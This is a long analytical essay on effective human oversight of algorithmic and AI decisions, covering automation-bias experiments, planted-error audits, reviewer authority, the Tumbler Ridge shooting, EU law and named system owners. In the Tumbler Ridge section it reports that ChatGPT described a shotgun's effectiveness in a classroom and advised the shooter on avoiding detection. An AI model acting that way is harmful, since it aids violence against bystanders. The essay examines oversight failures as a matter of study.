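A larger simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, gives firmer evidence of harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered participants' accuracy significantly below its baseline, while correct advice greatly improved their decisions. Whether the tendency to follow the AI helps or harms therefore depends on how often the AI is right.

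#### Evidence from real consultations and courts

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examines whether doctors in a real-world trial were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

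They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is reassuring about doctors' ordinary work but a weak test of whether they catch errors. If the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, the two sets of notes would look alike even if doctors followed it the few times it was wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite two studies from outside medicine, both of judges. The first was of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human error, not AI error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In the second, on bail decisions in Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Reviewers can therefore apply different criteria to different people, and their overrides can add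 bias that the scores alone would not have produced.

#### Why the hotline looks better than the experiments

The hotline results may look better partly because the task was different. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a true answer exists and people could in principle find it. When people have to predict the future, researchers more often find algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. The call workers were making predictions, so they may have trusted the score less from the start.

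The form of the output may matter too. A score of 14 gives a worker no reason to abandon their own view, while a chatbot can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis. This is only a plausible guess, because researchers haven't compared the two at the hotline. The two kinds of study also measured different things. The experimenters knew which answers were wrong, while the hotline researchers knew only which scores differed from the model's intended scores.

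### What helps people notice

Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information has to be available, and the person has to detect it and interpret it correctly. The wrong history in Allegheny was easy to check because the right information was available. In the mammogram experiment, the information was on the screen, so the radiologists must have failed to detect it or misinterpreted it. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others.

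#### Judging before seeing the output

If people form their own judgement first, the output can't influence where they look or what they expect to find. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order of judgement with 70 clinicians and a specially designed AI system. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician did in one arrangement and afterwards in the other. In both, it then summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

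According to a summary of the trial, clinicians were right 85 percent of the time when the AI went first, 82 percent when they judged first, and 75 percent with traditional resources. These results give no sign that judging first makes people more accurate overall. The trial didn't separately measure how clinicians handled wrong advice, where judging first should help most.

The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports on a sample of 58 cases from the trial. When the AI went second, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it went first, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. An AI that has read the clinician's answer may repeat the clinician's mistake, so a hospital that wants two independent opinions should also hide the clinician's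 answer from the AI.

Recording a first judgement also makes it possible to measure how people respond to the AI, which their final decisions alone would not show. Suppose a hospital records doctors' diagnoses before and after they see the output. In 20 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched to the wrong answer in 6 of them. In another 40 cases the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, and the doctor switched to the right answer in 24. The AI led to 18 more correct diagnoses overall, but doctors gave up a correct answer in 30 percent of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

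#### Independent information

A second source is most useful when the error can't have affected it. A benefits officer who checks a flag against the pay record that the model used won't catch an employer's typing error in that record, but a payslip or a call to the employer might reveal it.

The check also has to be practical. The review of medical education reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. An officer with a link to the right page of the payslip is more likely to check it than one who has to request the payslip from an archive.

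People also have to decide where to look. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

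The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught. Checking only borderline grades can miss errors in other grades, as sampling only cases just below an alert threshold can miss errors further below it. A university would therefore need to check a few random answers as well.

#### Explanations

An explanation could help a person find the flaw in an output, or make a wrong output more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group had no AI, while the others saw GPT-4's answers, including mistakes it made naturally. The third column covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

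| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65 percent when it ranked five diagnoses (counting only its first choice).

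The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the AI being right. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most.

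The result for the list of five is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. In about three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Radiologists may have assumed from the ranking that the AI had already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so the 80 percent may partly reflect harder cases.

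Other evidence on explanations is also mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit of AI for less experienced doctors, and that step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. It is reasonable to prefer explanations that a person can check. For example, "The report of 3 March lists a penicillin allergy" identifies a document the reader can check, unlike "the overall picture suggests an allergy".

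#### Warnings about doubtful outputs

A June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested more direct help. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors with this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

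This is encouraging, but the test probably favoured the traffic light. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models only had to detect flaws that ChatGPT had not produced. In practice, different models can make the same mistake, and a green light would then make a wrong answer look safer. The doctors also got both kinds of help together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) had already described the benefits of training overseers and of showing them confidence scores as inconsistent.

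#### Feedback on past decisions

People can learn which outputs to doubt only if they find out which ones were wrong. Gaube and colleagues recommend giving people feedback on past outcomes to help them interpret what they see, but did not test this. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people who shared a monitoring task worked harder when they expected individual feedback. This is evidence about effort, but a hard-working reviewer can still misjudge a convincing error.

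Benk and Miller's participants got feedback during their first ten puzzles and none during the last ten. Sensitivity improved in every group, but every group had feedback, so practice alone could explain this. People who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, also became more willing to say yes in the second half, which suggests that experience with a system can change people's threshold for saying yes as well as their skill.

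In ordinary work, people often get feedback on only one kind of mistake. A call worker may hear what an investigation found but learns much less about families the county never visited. If call workers heard only about needless investigations, they might become too reluctant to order one. An agency could correct for this by following up on a sample of the cases it closed and telling staff about both kinds of mistake.

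### Planted errors

An organisation usually doesn't know which outputs are wrong, so it can't calculate H from ordinary work. It can estimate H by planting errors of its own, as airport security does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-rays. A benefits agency could use the same method.

1. It invents a claimant and a flag that contains one specific mistake, such as another person's wages.
2. It records the mistake where the officer can't see it and puts the flag in the normal queue.
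3. It checks the final saved decision as well as what the officer clicked, because of slips like the one in London.
4. It removes the case before the system sends a letter or changes a payment.
5. It tells the officer the result soon afterwards, which also provides the feedback that ordinary work lacks.

The result also allows a rough estimate of how many real errors got through:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

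Suppose the agency plants 20 errors among 1,000 real flags. Officers catch 14 of them, or 70 percent, and also find 7 real errors. Dividing 7 by 0.70 gives an estimate of 10 real errors, so the officers probably missed about three. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 percent, which would put the number of real errors between 8 and 15. The agency would need many more tests to compare individual officers fairly.

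The estimate is also accurate only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If officers catch 70 percent of the planted errors but only 35 percent of the real ones, the 7 real errors they found were out of about 20, and they missed about 13. The agency can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes it has already found in real cases, but it will still be testing only the kinds of error it knows about. For example, nobody would have thought to plant the zeros in Allegheny's scores before someone discovered them.

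Planting also makes errors more common. Adding 20 planted errors to the 10 real ones raises the share of wrong flags from 1 percent to about 3 percent. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so officers may catch more errors while the tests are running. This is a good reason to keep planting errors, but the measured catch rate may not hold if the agency stops. The medical experiments are even further from normal work, with errors in 12 of 40 mammograms or half of the fictitious patients.

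Planted errors measure only H, so an officer who rejects every flag would get a perfect result. To estimate F, the agency needs a second officer to review some of the overridden real flags without knowing the first decision. It should report both rates to staff, because officers who fear missing a planted error may start overriding anything slightly unusual. They would then catch more planted errors without getting better at telling correct flags from wrong ones, and more claimants with correct flags would get the wrong decision.

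## Whether the recipient has the authority and time to refuse

A benefits officer who notices a wrong flag can correct it only if the agency gives them the power and the time. They also have to be willing, which is less likely if their manager wants them to agree with the system. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user's messages about gun violence alarmed staff at OpenAI, which runs the chatbot. OpenAI banned her but did not call the police, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families say that employees who wanted to warn the police could not make the final decision.

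### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take its purpose to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a benefits officer could lack it |
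|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The officer can cancel a flag, but the payment has already stopped |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | The officer sees a score but not the pay records |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available action and carry it out | The officer is too exhausted to concentrate |
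| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce risk while taking other people's interests into account | The officer earns a bonus for money recovered |

An overseer lacks causal power if they have only "pseudo-options", which seem to change something but don't. Examples are a broken stop button and an appeal to a manager who never reads appeals. An unattractive option is still real, so someone who can halt a production line has causal power however much the stoppage would cost.

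What matters is power over the harm. At Kenwood, the reviewers controlled the alert but could not stop the principal from contacting the police.

How much of each condition is enough depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a robot on an assembly line may need a stop button, while for a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its advice and report problems to its supplier. They deliberately leave terms like "sufficient" vague so that the definition fits many settings, which makes it hard to use as a pass/fail test. The definition also rests on argument, not on measurements of which overseers prevent harm. It is more useful for finding which condition is missing. Because all four conditions are necessary, more training won't make up for an officer's lack of authority.

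Measures that strengthen one condition can weaken another. People who have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they must file a report every time they override the system, they may accept an output they doubt because they can't fully explain why it is wrong. An agency could reduce this effect by also asking officers to explain a random sample of the decisions in which they agreed with the system.

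A recipient's other duties can also conflict with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also check the AI's rankings for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to find any. Faas and colleagues think more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but concede that designers may not be able to prevent people with conflicting interests from overseeing poorly. An employer could do more by giving the fairness check to someone who does not have to fill the post.

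### Blame without control

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions in the table are also what makes a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not responsible for preventing it. Other people may blame them anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could not control, which protects the system and the company behind it.

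The false diabetes diagnosis in London partly fits this description. The member of staff who saved the wrong summary had the power to prevent the mistake, so they were partly responsible. But they had not invented the diagnosis, and attributing the error only to their slip gives nobody a reason to fix the tool.

People without real control may not feel responsible either. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system involved in a drone crash. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt that they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how participants felt, so it can't show whether such people monitor less carefully. But it suggests that an employer can't make someone feel responsible just by putting their name on a form.

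People often reply that a named human at least gives victims someone to hold to account. This argument has some merit. After Michigan's automated fraud findings, for example, a federal appeals court held two supervisors immune from the plaintiffs' claims. Someone harmed by a decision that no person made may also find it very hard to get an explanation.

The reply is much stronger for explanations and repairs than for blame. An official can have a duty to explain a wrong decision and get it corrected without having caused it. Punishing an official who had no power to prevent the mistake does little for the next victim, because the official's replacement will face the same system with the same restrictions. On Sterz and colleagues' account, the reviewer and the organisation are both responsible if both had enough power, knowledge and self-control, so victims don't have to choose between them.

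### Time and targets in health insurance

American health insurers face accusations that their reviewers had too little time or freedom to disagree. Critics of Cigna say its doctors reviewed each case too briefly before refusing payment, which Cigna disputes. In the litigation against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, the plaintiffs claim that managers made staff keep close to its estimate. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage.

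An insurer could check whether its doctors have enough time to review claims. If a doctor needs four minutes to read a claim and the patient's notes, the doctor can review 120 claims in an eight-hour day. If the insurer expects 300 signatures, the doctor has about a minute and a half for each and will sign most denials without time to read the file. The doctor then has the authority to refuse to sign but doesn't know enough about the case to use it. Some claims do take only seconds, for instance when the policy plainly excludes a test, but the insurer should be able to show that all the fast decisions were of that kind.

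Targets cause a different problem. Suppose an algorithm estimates that a patient needs 17 days in a nursing home, and staff must stay within 10 percent of the estimate, or about 15 to 19 days. A reviewer believes the patient needs 25 days. If the software rejects that number, the reviewer lacks causal power, and the insurer has to change the software. If the software accepts it but a manager marks the reviewer down for it, the reviewer has causal power but also a strong reason not to use it, and the insurer has to change how it judges its staff.

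Keeping reviewers near a common estimate could prevent two patients with the same needs from getting very different care because different people handled their files. Close agreement with the estimate may also mean the algorithm is accurate. To find out, the insurer could ask clinicians who have not seen the estimates to assess a random sample of patients. If their answers vary much more widely than the approved stays, the target is probably overriding the reviewers' judgement.

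### Tumbler Ridge

#### The decision not to call the police

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources and relayed by Global News in *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. About a dozen employees then discussed whether to involve the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

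O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken company rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned her account but did not refer her because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary described such referrals as difficult decisions that also have to protect users' privacy.

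It isn't clear who at OpenAI made the decision, which Castanet attributes only to the company. The families allege in their lawsuits that the safety team urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. They also say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They allege that the leaders feared setting a precedent that would require OpenAI to report every similar user and create a team to do it.

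If these claims are true, the people who knew the messages best lacked the authority to act on them, and the people with that authority had a reason to stay silent. If the reviewers themselves concluded that the messages fell short of the threshold, the problem was the threshold, and the remedy would be different. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer, told Global News that it would be important to know whether OpenAI had documented its reasons for not contacting the police.

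#### What each side could see

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before shooting herself.

The police had already visited her home several times over mental health concerns, Castanet reports. They had also once held her under the province's mental health law, and the lawsuits allege that the authorities had temporarily removed guns from the home, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. OpenAI's reviewers had her messages but presumably knew nothing of this history. A referral would have let the police, who had not seen the messages, consider them alongside what they already knew.

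Nobody can know whether this would have saved the victims. David Eby, then the premier of British Columbia, said the attack could have been prevented. The police might have visited the home again, found no immediate danger and left. But an officer who knew about both the earlier visits and the messages would have had much better grounds to act than OpenAI or the police had separately.

The ban did little to reduce the danger outside ChatGPT, and it did not keep her off the service. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. A ban therefore has limited effect, and it can make matters worse if a reviewer loses sight of a dangerous user while believing that the case is closed.

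OpenAI has stressed in court that the later messages revealed little. It says that use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. However, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the shooter on how to avoid detection. Both accounts can be true, because a user can reveal an interest in shooting students without naming a particular school.

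#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI had also made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of its automated system's thresholds.

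The letter says that the company refined its criteria "several months ago", which would place the change before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because a company that loosens its criteria can apply them to accounts it has recently banned, but the letter does not mention any such check. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

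Officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. This would address the alleged conflict of interest more directly than new criteria, because outside experts would have no reason to protect the company's reputation. They would still need the power to make referrals themselves, because if they could only advise OpenAI, they would be in the same position as the employees in the families' account.

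#### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in April 2026. Altman had apologised to the town the week before for not alerting the police. Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reported further claims in September from teachers and from students who were at the school. By November there were 41 lawsuits, including ones filed by the province and the local school district.

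That month OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss them all. According to Infobae, they argue that the American constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech and that they had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had relied on a Californian duty to protect third parties, but the defendants say that this duty applies to licensed psychotherapists and that neither they nor ChatGPT is one. They also argue that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would defeat the claims that it is a defective product.

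On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the conversations secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she allowed OpenAI to hide one name and any practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. She ordered the parties to file the remaining text of the complaints publicly by 8 December and to negotiate over the full chat records. The order does not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. But the records could show how much information the reviewers had in June 2025, which is central to judging their decision fairly.

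Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose personal information when they believe there is a risk of significant harm, but it doesn't oblige them to. OpenAI was therefore free to decide whether to disclose, and it decided by its own threshold.

#### What a lower threshold would cost

A looser rule would catch more dangerous users but also report many more harmless ones. As a made-up example, suppose a company flags 100,000 users for violent messages in a year, and 10 of them are planning an attack.

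| Rule for calling the police | Planned attacks reported | Harmless users reported | Planned attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 196 | 6 |
| Looser | 8 | 4,992 | 2 |

The looser rule adds reports of four planned attacks and 4,796 harmless people, or about 1,200 harmless people for each additional attack. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next. A conversation at the door is a small imposition for a chance to prevent a massacre, but 1,200 armed searches would probably hurt someone. The police could also miss the genuine reports among the extra ones if they don't have enough officers to read them all.

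Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stricter reporting to flag more people wrongly. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he cites parents flagged by automated checks for child abuse images after photographing their child in the bath, and innocent people who struggled to get their names removed from no-fly lists.

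Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that a low threshold for reporting users to the police would encourage companies to watch them more closely, and that the duty to report would presumably spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. He wants companies to publish their criteria and the number of reports they make. He would judge OpenAI by its process and by whether it followed that process. That test alone is too generous, because a company could set an extremely high threshold and follow it. Geist partly answers this by suggesting that governments develop uniform standards if companies' own are too strict.

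Eby also wanted one national standard, with a minimum threshold for reporting. A common standard would take the choice away from companies that may suffer from making a report. The threshold need not be low, but lawmakers can't set it sensibly without figures like those in the table. Brian McQuinn, a researcher at the University of Regina, has asked for data on the people whom platforms ban for threatening violence and on whether anyone follows up. Without those data, nobody can tell how many of the banned people were dangerous.

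### What European law requires

#### Authority under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Geist notes that the law does not treat general-purpose systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, so these rules would probably not have covered OpenAI's decision even if it had concerned a user in Europe.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

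- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even if the provider builds in a stop button, the deployer must therefore authorize someone to use it. The article does not mention time. A deployer that gives reviewers 90 seconds for a four-minute task is hardly giving them the necessary support, but courts have not yet settled what "support" covers.

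Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of these articles with their four conditions. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding it correspond to epistemic access. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law deals with actions, not motives. A deployer could therefore give a reviewer full authority to override the system but reward them for never using that authority. Heavy fines give companies a reason to comply, but a reviewer's bonus could still conflict with their duty.

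The paper also points out that Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system's output but does not mention its input. The false zeros in Allegheny County and the averaged wages in Michigan were both faults in the input. A deployer should let reviewers see the data behind a score even if Article 14 does not clearly require it.

Under a 2026 amendment, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

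#### When a human decision is real under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Safeguards still apply to these decisions, including a right to contest many of them.

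European data protection regulators say that an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Human involvement must be meaningful, so the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. These requirements closely resemble causal power and epistemic access. A reviewer who signs 300 refusals a day without reading them would probably fail the test, whatever their job title.

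In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder case, in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender decided.

The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, neither company would have been accountable for the automated part, because the agency could have pointed to the lender's human decision and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The judgment also matters outside credit, since many organisations buy scores from suppliers and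 leave the final decision to their own staff.

It also leaves them to decide how much reliance is too much. The override rate can't show this, but an agency can test for it by changing only the score. It could take 100 closed cases with low-risk scores, give one group of officers the original files, and give another group copies with the scores changed to high-risk. If the two groups decide 10 of the cases differently, the officers rely mainly on the evidence, but if they decide 95 differently, the officers are simply following the score.

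## Named owners, and how single corrections lead to repairs

If a test shows that officers simply follow the score, the system's owner has to change the system, because an officer who handles one claim at a time can't. England's breast screening programme had no such owner. In May 2018 the health secretary announced that an estimated 450,000 women had missed their final invitation. Officials later cut the figure to 122,000, and an independent review concluded that only about 5,000 had clearly missed one.

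### Errors that no single case reveals

Suppose 50 benefits officers each decide 160 flags a month, and a fault makes 100 of the 8,000 flags wrong. Each officer overrides about two, too few to raise much suspicion of a fault, but anyone who read all the overrides together would find the same reason 100 times. Reading them together also makes unfair treatment of a group easier to see. Gaube and colleagues give monitoring fairness across many decisions as an example of longer-term oversight.

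Missed cases are harder to find because, with no output, there is no override to review. Someone has to compare the people who should have had an output with those who got one.

### The missing screening invitations

The English breast screening programme uses ordinary software, not AI, to choose whom to invite. Every three years, local screening units draw up lists of women, usually by doctors' practice. The software selects them by year of birth, so a woman normally gets her first invitation in the year she turns 50, 51 or 52 and her last in the year she turns 68, 69 or 70. According to the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), the programme had worked like this since the late 1980s.

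In November 2013 a new service specification, which sets out what the programme must deliver, changed the rule for repeat invitations. Units were to invite women again within 36 months of their previous screening, "until they reach the age of 71". Under this rule, a woman born in December 1945 and last screened in June 2013, at 67, was due another screening by June 2016, when she would still be 70. But the software left her off the routine list because she would turn 71 later that year. In areas taking part in AgeX, a trial of screening over a wider age range, a random draw decided whether she got an invitation.

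Staff who checked the list could not notice a woman who wasn't on it. She had little reason to complain, since the units told women by letter not to expect an automatic invitation if they would be 70 or over in three years' time. The national performance figures covered women aged "50-70" without defining whether that range ended at the 70th birthday or just before the 71st.

The 5,000 women whom units should have invited under either rule were also hard to spot. The Independent Breast Screening Review attributes these cases to mistakes with the complicated software, delays in local screening rounds and missed follow-up checks, for instance on women who had moved. If the cases were spread evenly over nine years and 78 units, each unit would have missed about seven women a year.

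#### Nobody owned the specification

Three organisations shared responsibility. The Department of Health and Social Care set the policy, NHS England paid for and managed the screening contracts, and Public Health England maintained the specification and checked quality. None of them could explain how the November 2013 specification had been signed off. Different organisations also ran the three linked computer systems behind the invitations, and nobody oversaw how the systems worked together. The Independent Breast Screening Review found "no senior responsible owner", despite plenty of meetings and reports.

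In March 2017 staff at one unit, City, Sandwell and Walsall, noticed that the software used only the year of birth and was excluding some women before they turned 71. They asked Hitachi, which maintained part of the software, to make it use the full date. Hitachi investigated and confirmed that the software was working as the programme had set it up, but a supplier can't decide whether the software or the specification should change. Public Health England began to uncover the problem only that December, while checking whether units that had left the trial were inviting the right women.

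### What an owner has to do

An owner's first duty is to keep one current statement of what the system should do, with the date and the name of whoever approved it. When that statement changes, the owner has to check the software, the letters and the staff instructions against it. In the screening programme, such a check would have shown that neither the software nor the letters matched the new rule.

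The owner also needs to read overrides and complaints from every site, including questions that staff send to a supplier. A copy of the 2017 query could have prompted someone to compare the software with the specification nine months before the investigation began.

If a system normally produces 400 flags a day and suddenly produces none, a daily count will reveal the fault. But the count would barely change if the software left out a small group of women. To find them, the owner could list everyone who is registered with a doctor and about to pass the upper age limit, then mark those with no invitation in the past three years. Public Health England could not examine such data nationally until it introduced a new system, BS-Select, in 2016.

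When a check reveals a fault, the owner must be able to stop the system, or the faulty part of it, and to order a look-back, which is a search for other people harmed by the same error. Both cost money and may embarrass the organisation, so an owner who needs permission for either may act too late.

An owner who leaves has to hand over what they know. Public Health England and NHS England took on their roles in 2013, when the government reorganised the health service, and the Independent Breast Screening Review found no evidence of a shared understanding of how the programme worked. A departing owner should pass on known faults, open complaints and unwritten customs, such as what "70" means in practice. The organisation should keep the owner's name on its register until a successor accepts the role.

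### How organisations name owners

#### Banks

American bank supervisors used to describe the role explicitly. Under guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), a "model owner" was ultimately accountable for a model's use and performance, and separate control staff had authority to restrict the model. Banks were also supposed to keep an inventory of their models, listing the people responsible for developing and validating each one.

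In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance still describes identifying the people responsible for key activities, from a model's development to its monitoring, as sound practice, but it no longer mentions a model owner or the analysis of overrides. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

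The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It might therefore not cover some of the rules that produced US Bank's capped alerts, even though a badly set rule can do as much damage as a bad model. KPMG (2026) reports that the supervisors plan to request information about banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

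Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk overall. A manager responsible for hundreds of models can't read the overrides of each one, so the bank still needs someone closer to each model to review them.

#### Public registers and AI agents

The British government's standard template for public records of algorithmic tools has a field for the senior responsible owner. A completed field can help outsiders find out whom to question about a tool, but it doesn't show that the owner reads complaints or has the power to stop the tool.

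Companies face a similar problem with AI agents, which may keep running after the employee who set them up has left. Microsoft's directory software lets a company record who is responsible for each agent. *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* defines an "owner" as a technical administrator who manages an agent's configuration. A "sponsor" is accountable for the agent's purpose, access reviews and lifecycle decisions, so the sponsor is closer to the person the screening programme lacked.

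A company can create many agents from one blueprint, and Microsoft allows the blueprint to have its own owners and sponsors. This is useful because a fault in the blueprint could affect every agent made from it. If each agent has a different sponsor, each sponsor may see only one odd result, so the blueprint's sponsor has to compare the results.

#### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the companies that develop the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities that these companies must assign:

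- Risk oversight means supervising how the company manages risk, typically at board level.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, usually as the head of the relevant work.
- Risk support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work.
- Risk assurance means giving an independent opinion, as an auditor does, on whether the arrangements are adequate.

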